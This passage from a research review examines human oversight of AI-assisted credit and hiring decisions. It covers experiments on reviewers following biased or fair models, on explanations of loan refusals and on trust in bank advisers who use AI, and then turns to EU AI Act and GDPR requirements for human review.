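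In the second step, the researchers trained two models for each task. The "generic" model used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each model predicted whether the applicant would be among the top 30% of borrowers or workers. In lending, the generic model had an accuracy of 0.917 and the fair one 0.845. A model that always predicted "no" would have scored about 0.70.

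"Fair" here means only that the model couldn't use gender or nationality directly. Other data, such as income, may still partly stand in for them. The researchers had first tried reweighting the training data to reduce bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

In the third step, the professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The two applicants in a pair usually differed in gender or nationality, but not both. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. Those in the lending task received whatever one of their chosen borrowers had decided to repay, which averaged about €4.40.

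### What the professionals knew about the AI

Before making any choices, participants rated the importance of each characteristic and said which kind of applicant they preferred. Participants with an AI then saw its priorities in the same format. The generic lending model gave high importance to gender, favoring men, and low importance to nationality, favoring Germans. The fair model marked both as irrelevant.

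Participants with the generic AI read in the instructions that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those with the fair AI read that relying on it would ensure they didn't discriminate. Participants then had to answer a comprehension question about whether the system discriminated. Of the 1,512 people who began the lending survey, 558 had to leave because they failed questions about the experiment.

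The decision screen showed the two applicants side by side, with a grade from −− to ++ for each characteristic and an overall grade at the bottom. In an example from the hiring task, a German man and a German woman had the same education, income and interview result. The man got a plus for gender, while the woman got a minus and a slightly lower grade for age. Overall, he got a plus and she got a minus.

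In most of the earlier experiments, reviewers had to work out when the AI was wrong. Here the researchers told reviewers about the flaw in advance, and the screen showed how it affected each applicant. Reviewers who wanted to correct for it could have ignored the gender and nationality grades. If people follow bad advice only because they can't see what is wrong with it, they should have followed the generic AI less than the fair one.

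Participants followed the fair and biased AIs equally often, although Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that the fair AI would have more influence. Participants didn't rate the fair AI as fairer either. In the lending task, the average fairness rating was about 2.7 out of 4, and the two AIs differed by only 0.03 points. People who said they had relied on the AI were not significantly more likely to follow it.

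### Ignored or influenced?

The Joint Research Centre's accounts seem to conflict on how much the AI influenced overseers' decisions. According to *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from EU Policy Lab, the centre's policy research group, overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The group's later article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), describes the decisions as influenced by AI recommendations.

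Participants agreed with the AI, choosing the applicant with the better overall grade, only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. A coin toss would agree with it 50% of the time. People would reach 55% if they followed the AI on one pair in ten and ignored it on the other nine (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). By comparison, lay people who used the LLM agent in the chat assistant experiment agreed with 89% of its recommendations.

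But the AI did have some influence. A better grade made people more likely to choose an applicant even after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics, so people's agreement with the AI wasn't just due to shared criteria such as high income.

A small influence can change the outcome when reviewers' own preferences are also weak. Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. If a recommendation for the man lowered this by five percentage points, to 49%, women would go from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage. This is only an illustration, because the generic AI didn't recommend the man in every pair, but it shows how people can disregard most of a model's advice and still pass on some of its bias.

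Participants also gave up money by ignoring the AI. The table compares the average results of the applicants they chose with those of the applicants the AI recommended.

| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
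| Recommended by the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Neither AI improved people's choices, and people who decided alone did no better than chance. In lending, following the generic AI would have brought in 10 more points per loan, and following the fair AI about 8 more. The gains would probably be smaller with new applicants, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the models scored.

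These results complicate the usual definition of overreliance, which treats each piece of advice as either right or wrong. A recommendation to lend to the man may correctly predict who will repay more and still be discriminatory. Participants relied too little on the generic AI if only repayment matters, but even their limited reliance did harm if equal treatment matters too. An interface that made them follow this model more closely would probably have increased both repayments and discrimination.

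### How human and AI biases combined

Without AI, participants as a whole favoured women, but this advantage disappeared with the fair AI. According to one part of the report, the generic AI only reduced the disadvantage for men, but the summary and the team's conference paper, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe a bias against women. A breakdown by gender shows a clear reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals.

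The generic AI made people less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for German applicants. The generic AI's nationality grades affected choices more clearly than its gender grades, although gender was much more important in the model. Participants had rated nationality as more important than gender, so they may have found the AI's advice on nationality easier to accept.

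These estimates combine lending and hiring, and Gaudeul and colleagues don't give the AI's effects on bias separately for each. They do separate the decisions made without AI, and in those the banking professionals showed no significant bias by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income. The preference for women that the fair AI seemed to remove must therefore have come mainly from the hiring task, so the estimates are weak evidence that a fair model makes loan officers less biased about gender.

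People who had said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and this effect was about as large with the fair AI as with the generic AI or no AI. The same reviewer could therefore pass on a model's bias and also overrule a fair model because of their own preferences.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a recommendation changes the chance of choosing an applicant by five percentage points, and that a reviewer's preference for Germans adds four points to the chance of choosing a German. The table shows the chance that the reviewer chooses a German over an equally qualified Italian.

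| AI recommends | Reviewer with no preference | Reviewer who prefers Germans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 54% |
| The German | 55% | 59% |
| The Italian | 45% | 49% |

If a fair AI recommended the German in half the pairs and the Italian in the other half, the reviewer who prefers Germans would choose the German 54% of the time, the same as without AI. This reviewer overrules 49% of the recommendations for Italians but only 41% of those for Germans, and so follows 59% of the latter. If a biased AI recommended the German in 80% of pairs, the reviewer would choose the German in 0.8 × 59% + 0.2 × 49% = 57% of them. The reviewer's bias and the AI's bias add up, even though the reviewer gives every recommendation the same weight.

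The conference paper concludes that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. The same would be true of the reviewer in the table. This pattern doesn't show that people trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, a tendency researchers call selective adherence. If they had, their preferences should have had a stronger effect with an AI than without one, but the experiment found no consistent difference.

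Evidence from public administration is also mixed. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found no selective adherence among 1,345 civil servants, unlike in their earlier experiments with citizens. They ran the civil servant study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Their post hoc explanation is that the scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, seeing the harm an algorithm has done may affect reviewers more than a written warning.

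In the table's example, a fair AI leaves a reviewer's average bias unchanged. This matches the nationality result for the fair AI but not the gender result. Perhaps the explanation about discrimination made participants more careful about gender, or the blank space where a gender grade would have been drew their attention to other characteristics. The study could have tested the first possibility by adding a group that read about discrimination but had no AI.

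### Could a fair model make discrimination more precise?

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory by Khan (2023) that even an unbiased model can help a biased person discriminate. Suppose a woman would repay 120 points and a man 110, and a lender who prefers men will choose the woman only if she would repay at least 20 points more. With accurate AI predictions, the lender always chooses the man. Without AI, the lender has to guess, and might mistakenly estimate 130 for the woman and 100 for the man, and so give her the loan.

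If the AI's predictions had helped participants discriminate more precisely, their stated preferences should have predicted their choices more strongly when they had the AI. They didn't, which is reassuring for lenders that want to use a fair model. But participants hardly used the predictions, so they had little opportunity to discriminate this way. The danger could be greater at a bank whose loan officers trust the model's estimate of repayment and then adjust the decision to fit their own preferences.

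### Company interests and rules for overrides

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Many put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One interviewee in finance said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people." Many said they would follow company instructions, and some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

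This suggests that a warning about discrimination may not be enough, partly because a loan officer who sees the model's preferences as company policy won't necessarily think of them as errors to correct. But the experiment gave participants no company policy to follow, so the interviews may be better evidence of how they behave at work than of why they followed the two AIs equally often. The 13 interviewees were also volunteers, and may have thought more about AI than their colleagues.

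The professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. One said staff at their company could depart from a system's suggestion if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their own assessment. Similarly, officers at the Chinese small business lender had to write down what they learned in the interview.

The interviewees also thought they were better than the AI at judging how an applicant's characteristics fitted together. The screen may have encouraged this belief. Its explanations came from LIME, a method that approximates a complex model's behaviour in a single case with a simple sum of positive and negative contributions. The models could take combinations into account, for example by treating a low income differently for a young applicant and an older one. The display did not show this, which gave people a mistaken reason to distrust the advice.

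Several participants asked for more detailed scores and explanations. One in human resources wanted a scale from 0 to 100. Many loan specialists similarly chose the full score, even though they had done better with a simple signal. Some interviewees welcomed explanations as reassurance about their own decisions. That benefit is doubtful in human review, because reviewers who want reassurance may not look for mistakes.

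Professionals in finance also wanted to know whether recommendations had turned out to be right. A lender can tell them this only for loans it made, a limit known as the selective labels problem. If the model ranks women or Italians too low, most of the evidence of that error will be missing, because it would have come from loans the lender didn't make.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations give reviewers guidelines for overrides, ask them to explain each one, and monitor final decisions for bias. The experiment did not test any of these measures. Checking only the overrides could reveal a reviewer who overrules a fair model to favour Germans, but not one who accepts a biased model's recommendations, because accepting them leaves no override to examine. A lender would also have to compare the final decisions for similar applicants from different groups.

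### From a trust game to a bank

Borrowers in the lending task had all the money they needed to repay, so the amount they returned depended on generosity or a sense of fairness, which is quite different from credit risk. Lenders had no credit history to examine, and the "interview score" came from a questionnaire about the arithmetic task. Banking experience probably did little to help lenders predict who would be generous.

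This may explain why participants did no better than chance and gave little weight to the information on the screen. In the group without AI, applicants' characteristics and participants' stated preferences together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Loan officers who know their model predicts defaults well might follow it much more closely. If they agreed with a biased model 90% of the time, they would pass on far more of its bias than the professionals in this experiment did.

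The stakes were also small. Ten extra points from a loan were worth 43 cents, and participants who discriminated didn't risk a complaint, a lawsuit or their job. Real penalties might make reviewers more careful about a biased recommendation, or more afraid to overrule the system. Participants also had to choose one applicant from each pair, while a loan officer can often approve both or neither.

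The two AIs differed in accuracy as well as fairness, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the lending task, borrowers recommended by the fair AI repaid about five points less than those recommended by the generic one. Participants got no feedback on repayment and rated the two AIs as about equally accurate, so they probably hadn't noticed the difference. But some may have assumed that the generic AI would predict better because it had more information about applicants. This could have made the generic AI more attractive and cancelled out any deterrent effect of the warning. A study could isolate the warning's effect by comparing a fair and a biased model with the same accuracy and telling participants that they were equally accurate.

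## What borrowers and bank customers are shown

When a reviewer lets a mistaken refusal through, the applicant may still notice it. Applicants know their own income and debts, and they have a reason to complain. In the US, lenders must send a notice when they refuse credit, partly so that people can see where they fell short and correct errors, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Complaints can reveal wrongful refusals that don't appear in a lender's repayment records.

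What the lender shows applicants affects whether they notice a mistake. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an online experiment with 8,860 UK adults, run for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms.

### Five credit card decisions

Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card. For each of five applications, they saw a profile, which they had to assume was true, and a message from the lender. The message gave the lender's decision and explained how an algorithm had helped. Participants then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

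Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, always as a table:

- The data list showed six facts available to the algorithm, such as income and late payments, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. A note said that the algorithm didn't always consider all of them.
- The factor table showed only the facts the algorithm had considered, how important each one was, and whether it made approval more or less likely.
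- The combined table added sources and averages to the factor table.
- The last version was the combined table plus the exact rule behind the decision.

Two of the five decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals. In one of the refusals, the lender had used wrong data. Its message listed a debt collection account opened in the past two years, but the applicant's profile showed none.

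The other two refusals came from flawed logic. The algorithm rejected one applicant because of a single debt collection account, although they earned £180,000 and were using only 11% of their credit limit. It rejected another without taking their £280,000 income into account. That applicant had one late payment, was using 80% of their credit limit and had paid off very little.

The table shows how many participants challenged each wrongful refusal.

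| Mistake | Data list | Factor table | Combined | Combined + rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Relied on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

With the data list, participants spotted the wrong data about 2 percentage points less often than with the factor table or the combined table, but they challenged flawed logic 6 to 20 points more often. Over all five decisions, they judged 82% correctly with the data list and 75% with the combined table and rule.

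At least 93% of every group accepted each of the correct decisions, so the data list didn't simply make people more suspicious in general. But the correct refusal was an easy case, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit. The experiment therefore can't show whether a data list would lead to more unfounded complaints about borderline refusals.

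### Giving the right reason

Noticing that something is wrong may not be enough to get a decision reconsidered, because the lender said in its message that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. Participants who challenged a decision picked their reason from a list, and the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many picked the right one.

When the data were wrong, 69% of challengers in the data list group gave the right reason, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Multiplying these figures by the share who challenged the decision shows that 64% of the whole data list group challenged it for the right reason, compared with 73% to 76% of the other groups. By this measure, the data list's disadvantage is about ten points, larger than the first table suggests.

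The same calculation for the ignored income gives 31% with the data list and 14% to 16% with the other explanations, so even with the best explanation, more than two thirds of participants would not have sent the lender the right complaint. When the algorithm had relied too much on one fact, few people said so, but most of those who challenged the refusal said the algorithm had ignored other relevant information, which is nearly the same objection.

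### Why more information can hide an error

Belton and colleagues offer two explanations and stress that both are hypotheses. One is that an error is harder to find among more figures. In the case with wrong data, the data list had six rows and the factor table had only one row, which contained the mistake. They cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which showing people more information made them worse at detecting a model's mistakes.

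But the amount of information can't fully explain the results. The version with the rule also had only one row in this case, and people did no better with it than with the six-row list.

The other explanation is that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether the lender applied it correctly and forget to ask whether the logic itself makes sense. For the applicant who earned £180,000, the rule amounted to refusing anyone with a debt collection account in the past two years. The applicant had one, so a participant could easily have accepted the refusal because it followed the rule.

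The best evidence for this is the comparison between the two combined versions, which were identical except for the rule. Adding the rule reduced challenges from 71% to 59% when the algorithm relied on one fact, and from 36% to 31% when it ignored income. It also reduced challenges to the wrong data by 2 points, although the rule gave participants no reason to think the data were right.

The data list may also have helped by showing an applicant's strengths. It put the £280,000 income next to an average of £43,166, while the other tables left income out because the algorithm hadn't considered it. All participants could see the income in the profile, but those with the other tables had to notice that the row was missing. Like the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed, some may have filled the gap themselves, by assuming that the algorithm had considered the income.

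A lender could show all the data and mark which facts the algorithm used. This might make wrong data and missing factors easier to see, but none of the four explanations did this.

### Confidence without better judgement

The data list was the least reassuring explanation. Among participants who saw it, 72% felt confident about disagreeing with an algorithm-assisted decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups, and 62% thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78%. The other groups were better at identifying the most important factor in a decision, but this didn't help them recognise when the algorithm had given it too much weight.

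The FCA annex shows that respondents were asked how confident they would feel disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone can be ready to complain about a wrong decision and still not notice one. The answers may therefore be accurate, but they were a poor guide to which explanation worked best overall.

Real applicants would probably find wrong data less often than these participants did. Participants saw the true profile next to the lender's message, while a real applicant may not remember every late payment or know what is in their credit file. But someone who needs the credit may read the message more carefully.

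It is also debatable whether the two refusals based on flawed logic were wrong. Belton and colleagues labelled decisions right or wrong using predictions from a simplified model, and the applicants were hypothetical, so there were no repayments to check. A careful lender might well hesitate over someone who earns £280,000 but is using most of a £2,000 credit limit. Every group in the experiment also received an explanation, so it can only compare the four versions with one another.

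### Advice from a banker who uses AI

Every message in the FCA experiment said that the algorithm didn't make decisions on its own but helped the lender's credit card officers find risky applications. Some participants may have missed this. Only 46% of the data list group, and 34% of those who saw the rule, later chose the correct description, in which the algorithm compares applicants with similar people and flags the risky ones for manual review. One of the wrong answers also mentioned manual review, so more participants may have understood that the algorithm didn't decide alone.

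Because all the messages mentioned the officers, the experiment can't show whether human involvement makes people more willing to accept a decision. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a field experiment on investment advice at a large German savings bank. The customers were deciding whether to invest in other people's personal loans, so they were in the position of lenders, not borrowers.

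In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten past loans. They recommended whether to invest, saw an AI's rating of the default risk, and could then change their recommendation. Their agreement with the AI's own recommendations, which they didn't see, rose from about 59% to 70%. The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not significant (p = .23).

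Yang and colleagues then picked ten loans to show to customers, with either the AI's advice or the bankers' most common advice. Each set of advice was right about seven loans. The bankers had corrected one of the AI's three mistakes, repeated the other two and added one of their own. In one of the repeated mistakes, the AI had rated the loan as low risk, while the bankers usually rated it as high risk but still recommended investing. The borrower defaulted.

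The analysis covers 130 customers who visited two of the bank's branches. For each loan, they had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided both before and after getting advice. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second, but with no mention of the AI.

Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a manager working with an AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time from the manager with the AI and 68% of the time from the AI alone. The difference was 21 points for riskier loans and not significant for safer ones. Leaving out any mention of the AI had no significant effect, which suggests that customers cared about the banker's involvement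 rather than the combination of banker and AI.

Human involvement therefore changed customers' willingness to follow the advice, with no sign that it improved the advice itself.

### Did the customers benefit?

Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. They analysed the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to losing the whole €100, so this figure is not the average gain in euros. A customer who followed all the AI's advice would have ended up with an average of about €107 per loan, and one who followed all the bankers' advice with about €111, so following the advice more closely could not have made customers 45% richer.

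Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it. Some customers may still have preferred the result after the advice, since avoiding a total loss can be worth giving up some profit.

Customers who got advice from a banker also read that the banker's pay depended on serving their interests and that the banker had no incentive to mislead them. They may have responded to this assurance as much as to the banker's involvement.

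A later online experiment with 87 participants removed most of these differences. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it 71% of the time when it came from a banker using AI and 65% when it came from AI alone. After adjusting for other factors, the difference was 7.1 points and statistically significant. This effect was about half the size of the one at the bank, though the two estimates do not differ significantly.

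Participants' earlier beliefs about how accurate bankers and AI are did not explain the difference. Yang and colleagues think emotional trust explains it, meaning that people felt more comfortable relying on a banker, especially when unsure of their own decisions. This is plausible, but participants rated their trust only after deciding, so that trust may partly be a result of following the advice.

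### What advertising human review might do

As with the simple signal for loan specialists, following advice more often helps customers only if the advice is usually right. Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement could also lead customers to rely too much on poor advice.

Many people want a person involved. In Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK consumers, 42% ranked preferring to speak to a human among their three main barriers to using AI for their finances. 59% were highly concerned that more AI in financial services would mean they couldn't discuss their needs with a real person. The survey was mostly about AI tools consumers might use themselves, so it is weak evidence of how they would view a lender's decision.

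A lender that advertises human review may therefore gain trust even if its reviewers rarely correct the model. The bank's customers could not easily tell whether the banker had improved the AI's advice, and loan applicants know even less about what a reviewer did with their file. Applicants who read that a loan officer has checked a refusal may also feel less need to look for mistakes in it, which would make them less likely to catch any the officer missed.

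The savings bank result may not apply to borrowers, because investors can ignore advice, while a refused borrower can only accept the decision or challenge it. None of these studies tested whether it does. Researchers could test this by repeating the FCA experiment with and without the sentence about credit card officers.

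## What EU law asks of human review in credit scoring

EU law relies on human reviewers to limit harm from AI systems, but a written warning did not make professionals more careful in the experiment on biased advice. The two laws that matter most for lending are the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee certain AI systems, and the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement.

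### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. In the copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, these include systems meant to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. This entry doesn't cover models that assess companies. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, lists scores that support decisions on consumer credit or mortgages as high-risk, even when a credit agency calculates the score and another firm uses it. A chatbot that helps people complete an application is not high-risk if it plays no part in the credit assessment.

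Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with suitable interface tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output
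- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, here the lender, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per application or a share of mistakes that reviewers must catch.

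These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would cover systems that assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and the new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 14*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) says in its recitals that late technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance harder than expected.

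The amendments left Articles 14 and 26(2) unchanged but weakened a related duty. Lenders previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When a reviewer may not count

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's consent. A lender might hope to avoid Article 22 altogether by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

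In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025, *Crediting Humans*). If only the bank's last step counted, an applicant could be left unprotected, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could say that a person had decided.

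Züger and colleagues conclude that a process is still automated if the reviewer accepts the system's recommendation without further thought. In earlier guidance, EU data protection authorities similarly distinguished a "token gesture" from review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Better together?*, a 2025 paper on oversight and fairness by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi.

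Laux and Ruschemeier read the SCHUFA ruling as applying even when the reviewer has real power to decide differently, if the score still determines the outcome. On that reading, a lender could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and let them overrule the model, as the AI Act requires, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Those decisions may be legal under one of the GDPR's exceptions.

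The phrase "draws strongly" doesn't specify how often reviewers can agree with the model. An agreement rate would be a poor test anyway, because it doesn't show whether reviewers read the files. A lender with an accurate model could lower the rate by telling reviewers to overrule some recommendations at random, which would make the process look more human but lead to worse decisions.

In 2025, the Court added a duty to explain automated credit assessments (case C-203/22). Züger and colleagues quote the ruling as requiring a description that lets people understand which of their personal data the system used and "in what way". This could help applicants challenge a refusal, but it can't replace a good reviewer. In the FCA's experiment with borrowers, showing people the algorithm's exact rule made them less likely to challenge a refusal based on flawed logic.

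### Can the law require awareness of a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and they find no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only automation bias. The Act requires the provider to enable reviewers to be aware of this bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that lenders should share the duty for the causes they control. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The lender has more control over workload, tiredness, training and accountability, which also affect how much reviewers defer to a system. Even an excellent warning from the provider may not help a reviewer who has two minutes per file.

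Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning about overreliance in the user manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Someone therefore has to check whether the warning works. If it doesn't, evidence that reviewers deferred too much could help show a breach of the Act, which can lead to a large fine.

That evidence is hard to get. One bad approval proves little, since a careful reviewer could make the same mistake. Researchers usually detect automation bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, and recreating a lender's process for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the lender told its reviewers and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Thirty approvals in ten minutes would suggest inattention, but a fast decision on an easy application may be sound.

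To show that a reviewer was biased, the expert also needs to know what the right decision was. This is hard to establish for repayment, because no one can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and harder for fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier research on hiring, in which a provider requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair under the provider's rule, but a reviewer may reasonably disagree when the difference is a single person. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios like this.

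Naming only one bias could also encourage the opposite mistake. A cautious provider might design the interface to cast doubt on the system's recommendations, so that reviewers overrule more of them. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the resulting errors could harm both lenders and applicants. A stronger warning about overreliance could do particular harm with reviewers who already give the model too little weight, as some of the US loan specialists seemed to.

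Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost. A checklist reviewed by psychologists would be cheaper. They thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act itself any time soon. Lawmakers did amend it a year later, but didn't change Article 14.

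### The case for human oversight

Corrêa and colleagues are more optimistic that oversight can improve fairness, because a reviewer can correct biased output and consider circumstances that the model ignores. The law can also hold a person responsible for an unfair decision, but not a model. They accept that reviewers often over-rely on AI, but treat this as a reason to organise review better, with enough time, proper training and the authority to overrule.

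Corrêa and colleagues think the Act only partly meets that standard. It doesn't protect reviewers' time or explicitly require providers and deployers to plan oversight together before the system goes into use. It also rests on the assumption that explanations help, although research shows that they can increase trust in a malfunctioning system. Corrêa and colleagues want deployers to test the reviewer's tasks before assigning them. They also want interfaces that let deployers hide the AI's output until the reviewer has made an independent check.

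The experiments on deciding first give that last idea only mixed support. Corrêa and colleagues base their case on a literature review, so they describe what good oversight would need but don't show that a lender can achieve it. The microloan experiments are better evidence that a lender can.

### How German lenders organise review

Züger and colleagues, most of them at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, studied human review of consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They began with published material and a round table of 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and representatives of SCHUFA and of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. After each round, the researchers updated a model of the people and systems involved in a loan decision and used it to identify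 what influences the reviewers.

The lenders' software combines the bank's own data with a credit agency's score and displays a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software's result is uncertain, and a risk analyst then reviews the application largely independently of the recommendation.

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) reports that front-desk staff have no authority to decide clear cases but can sometimes start a manual process for unusual ones. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the software registered only that he had no income.

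This arrangement reserves human judgement for cases where the software has low confidence. It works less well when the software is wrong with high confidence, because a mistaken red light is reviewed only if someone at the front desk notices the mistake. The legal position probably differs by colour. An analyst who reassesses a yellow case is doing real review, but if staff can't change a red light, the refusal looks like an automated decision even when a person delivers it.

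Züger and colleagues identified seven factors related to the reviewers and seven related to the technology, as well as outside pressures such as staff shortages. One of the human factors is discretion, which risk analysts have a lot of, but this doesn't guarantee better decisions. One adviser described colleagues who reject an applicant because the bank once had a default in the same industry, which the adviser thought a machine would not do.

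**Time** is not a separate factor in the study, so the evidence on it is indirect. One interviewee said experienced staff quickly know where to look in a file. Züger and colleagues add that routine can also cause mistakes when people apply familiar patterns without thinking.

Reviewers who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may examine a file for longer, but they may also be less willing to depart from the recommendation. A reviewer whose bonus depends on loan volume may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts.

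Some staff also misunderstood the software and called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. HIIG warns that people who don't understand a system may either accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Article 14 is meant to prevent this, but it may not apply to these systems, because simple rule-based software can fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably falls outside it. For lenders that use such software, the GDPR may remain the more important law even after December 2027.

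The study describes well how lenders say they work, but Züger and colleagues did not observe decisions or compare them with repayments. Their conclusion that human expertise is indispensable is therefore based largely on the views of people in the industry, many of whom provide that expertise.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight is effective. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether reviewers have been trained on automation bias. This is cheap, but a lender could tick every box even if its reviewers never catch a mistake. The auditor could instead give reviewers some wrong outputs and see whether they notice, which takes more money and expertise.

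A lender could do this by adding test applications to the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are. The best errors to plant are ones a reviewer can verify, such as a misread payslip or a debt that belongs to someone else. A wrong forecast is less suitable, because a single default doesn't prove that approving the loan was a mistake.

The test also needs applications with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who overruled everything would get a perfect score. In this invented example, two reviewers each see 40 wrong recommendations and 60 right ones. The last two columns show what would happen if the reviewers behaved the same way in everyday work, with a model that is right 90% of the time.

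| | Wrong advice overruled | Right advice overruled | Everyday override rate | Everyday accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 28 of 40 (70%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 16% | 88% |
| Reviewer B | 6 of 40 (15%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 15% | 78% |

The reviewers' everyday override rates are almost the same, but only reviewer A can tell good advice from bad. Reviewer A would still do slightly worse than the model alone, because right recommendations are much more common than wrong ones. To beat the model, A would have to overrule fewer than about 8% of the right recommendations. A lender could therefore prove that its review is real and also find that the review makes decisions less accurate.

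With only 40 planted errors, the margin of error on A's 70% is about 14 percentage points either way, so the lender would need to run more tests or pool results across reviewers. It would also have to repeat the tests, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to do so or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) explicitly requires testing reviewers with planted errors. Langer and colleagues wrote while standards bodies were still working on the details of oversight, and they warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. DLA Piper (2026) notes that banks already face strict rules on their credit models. Züger and colleagues describe German audits that check staffing and legal compliance, but they don't mention any that test whether reviewers catch mistakes.
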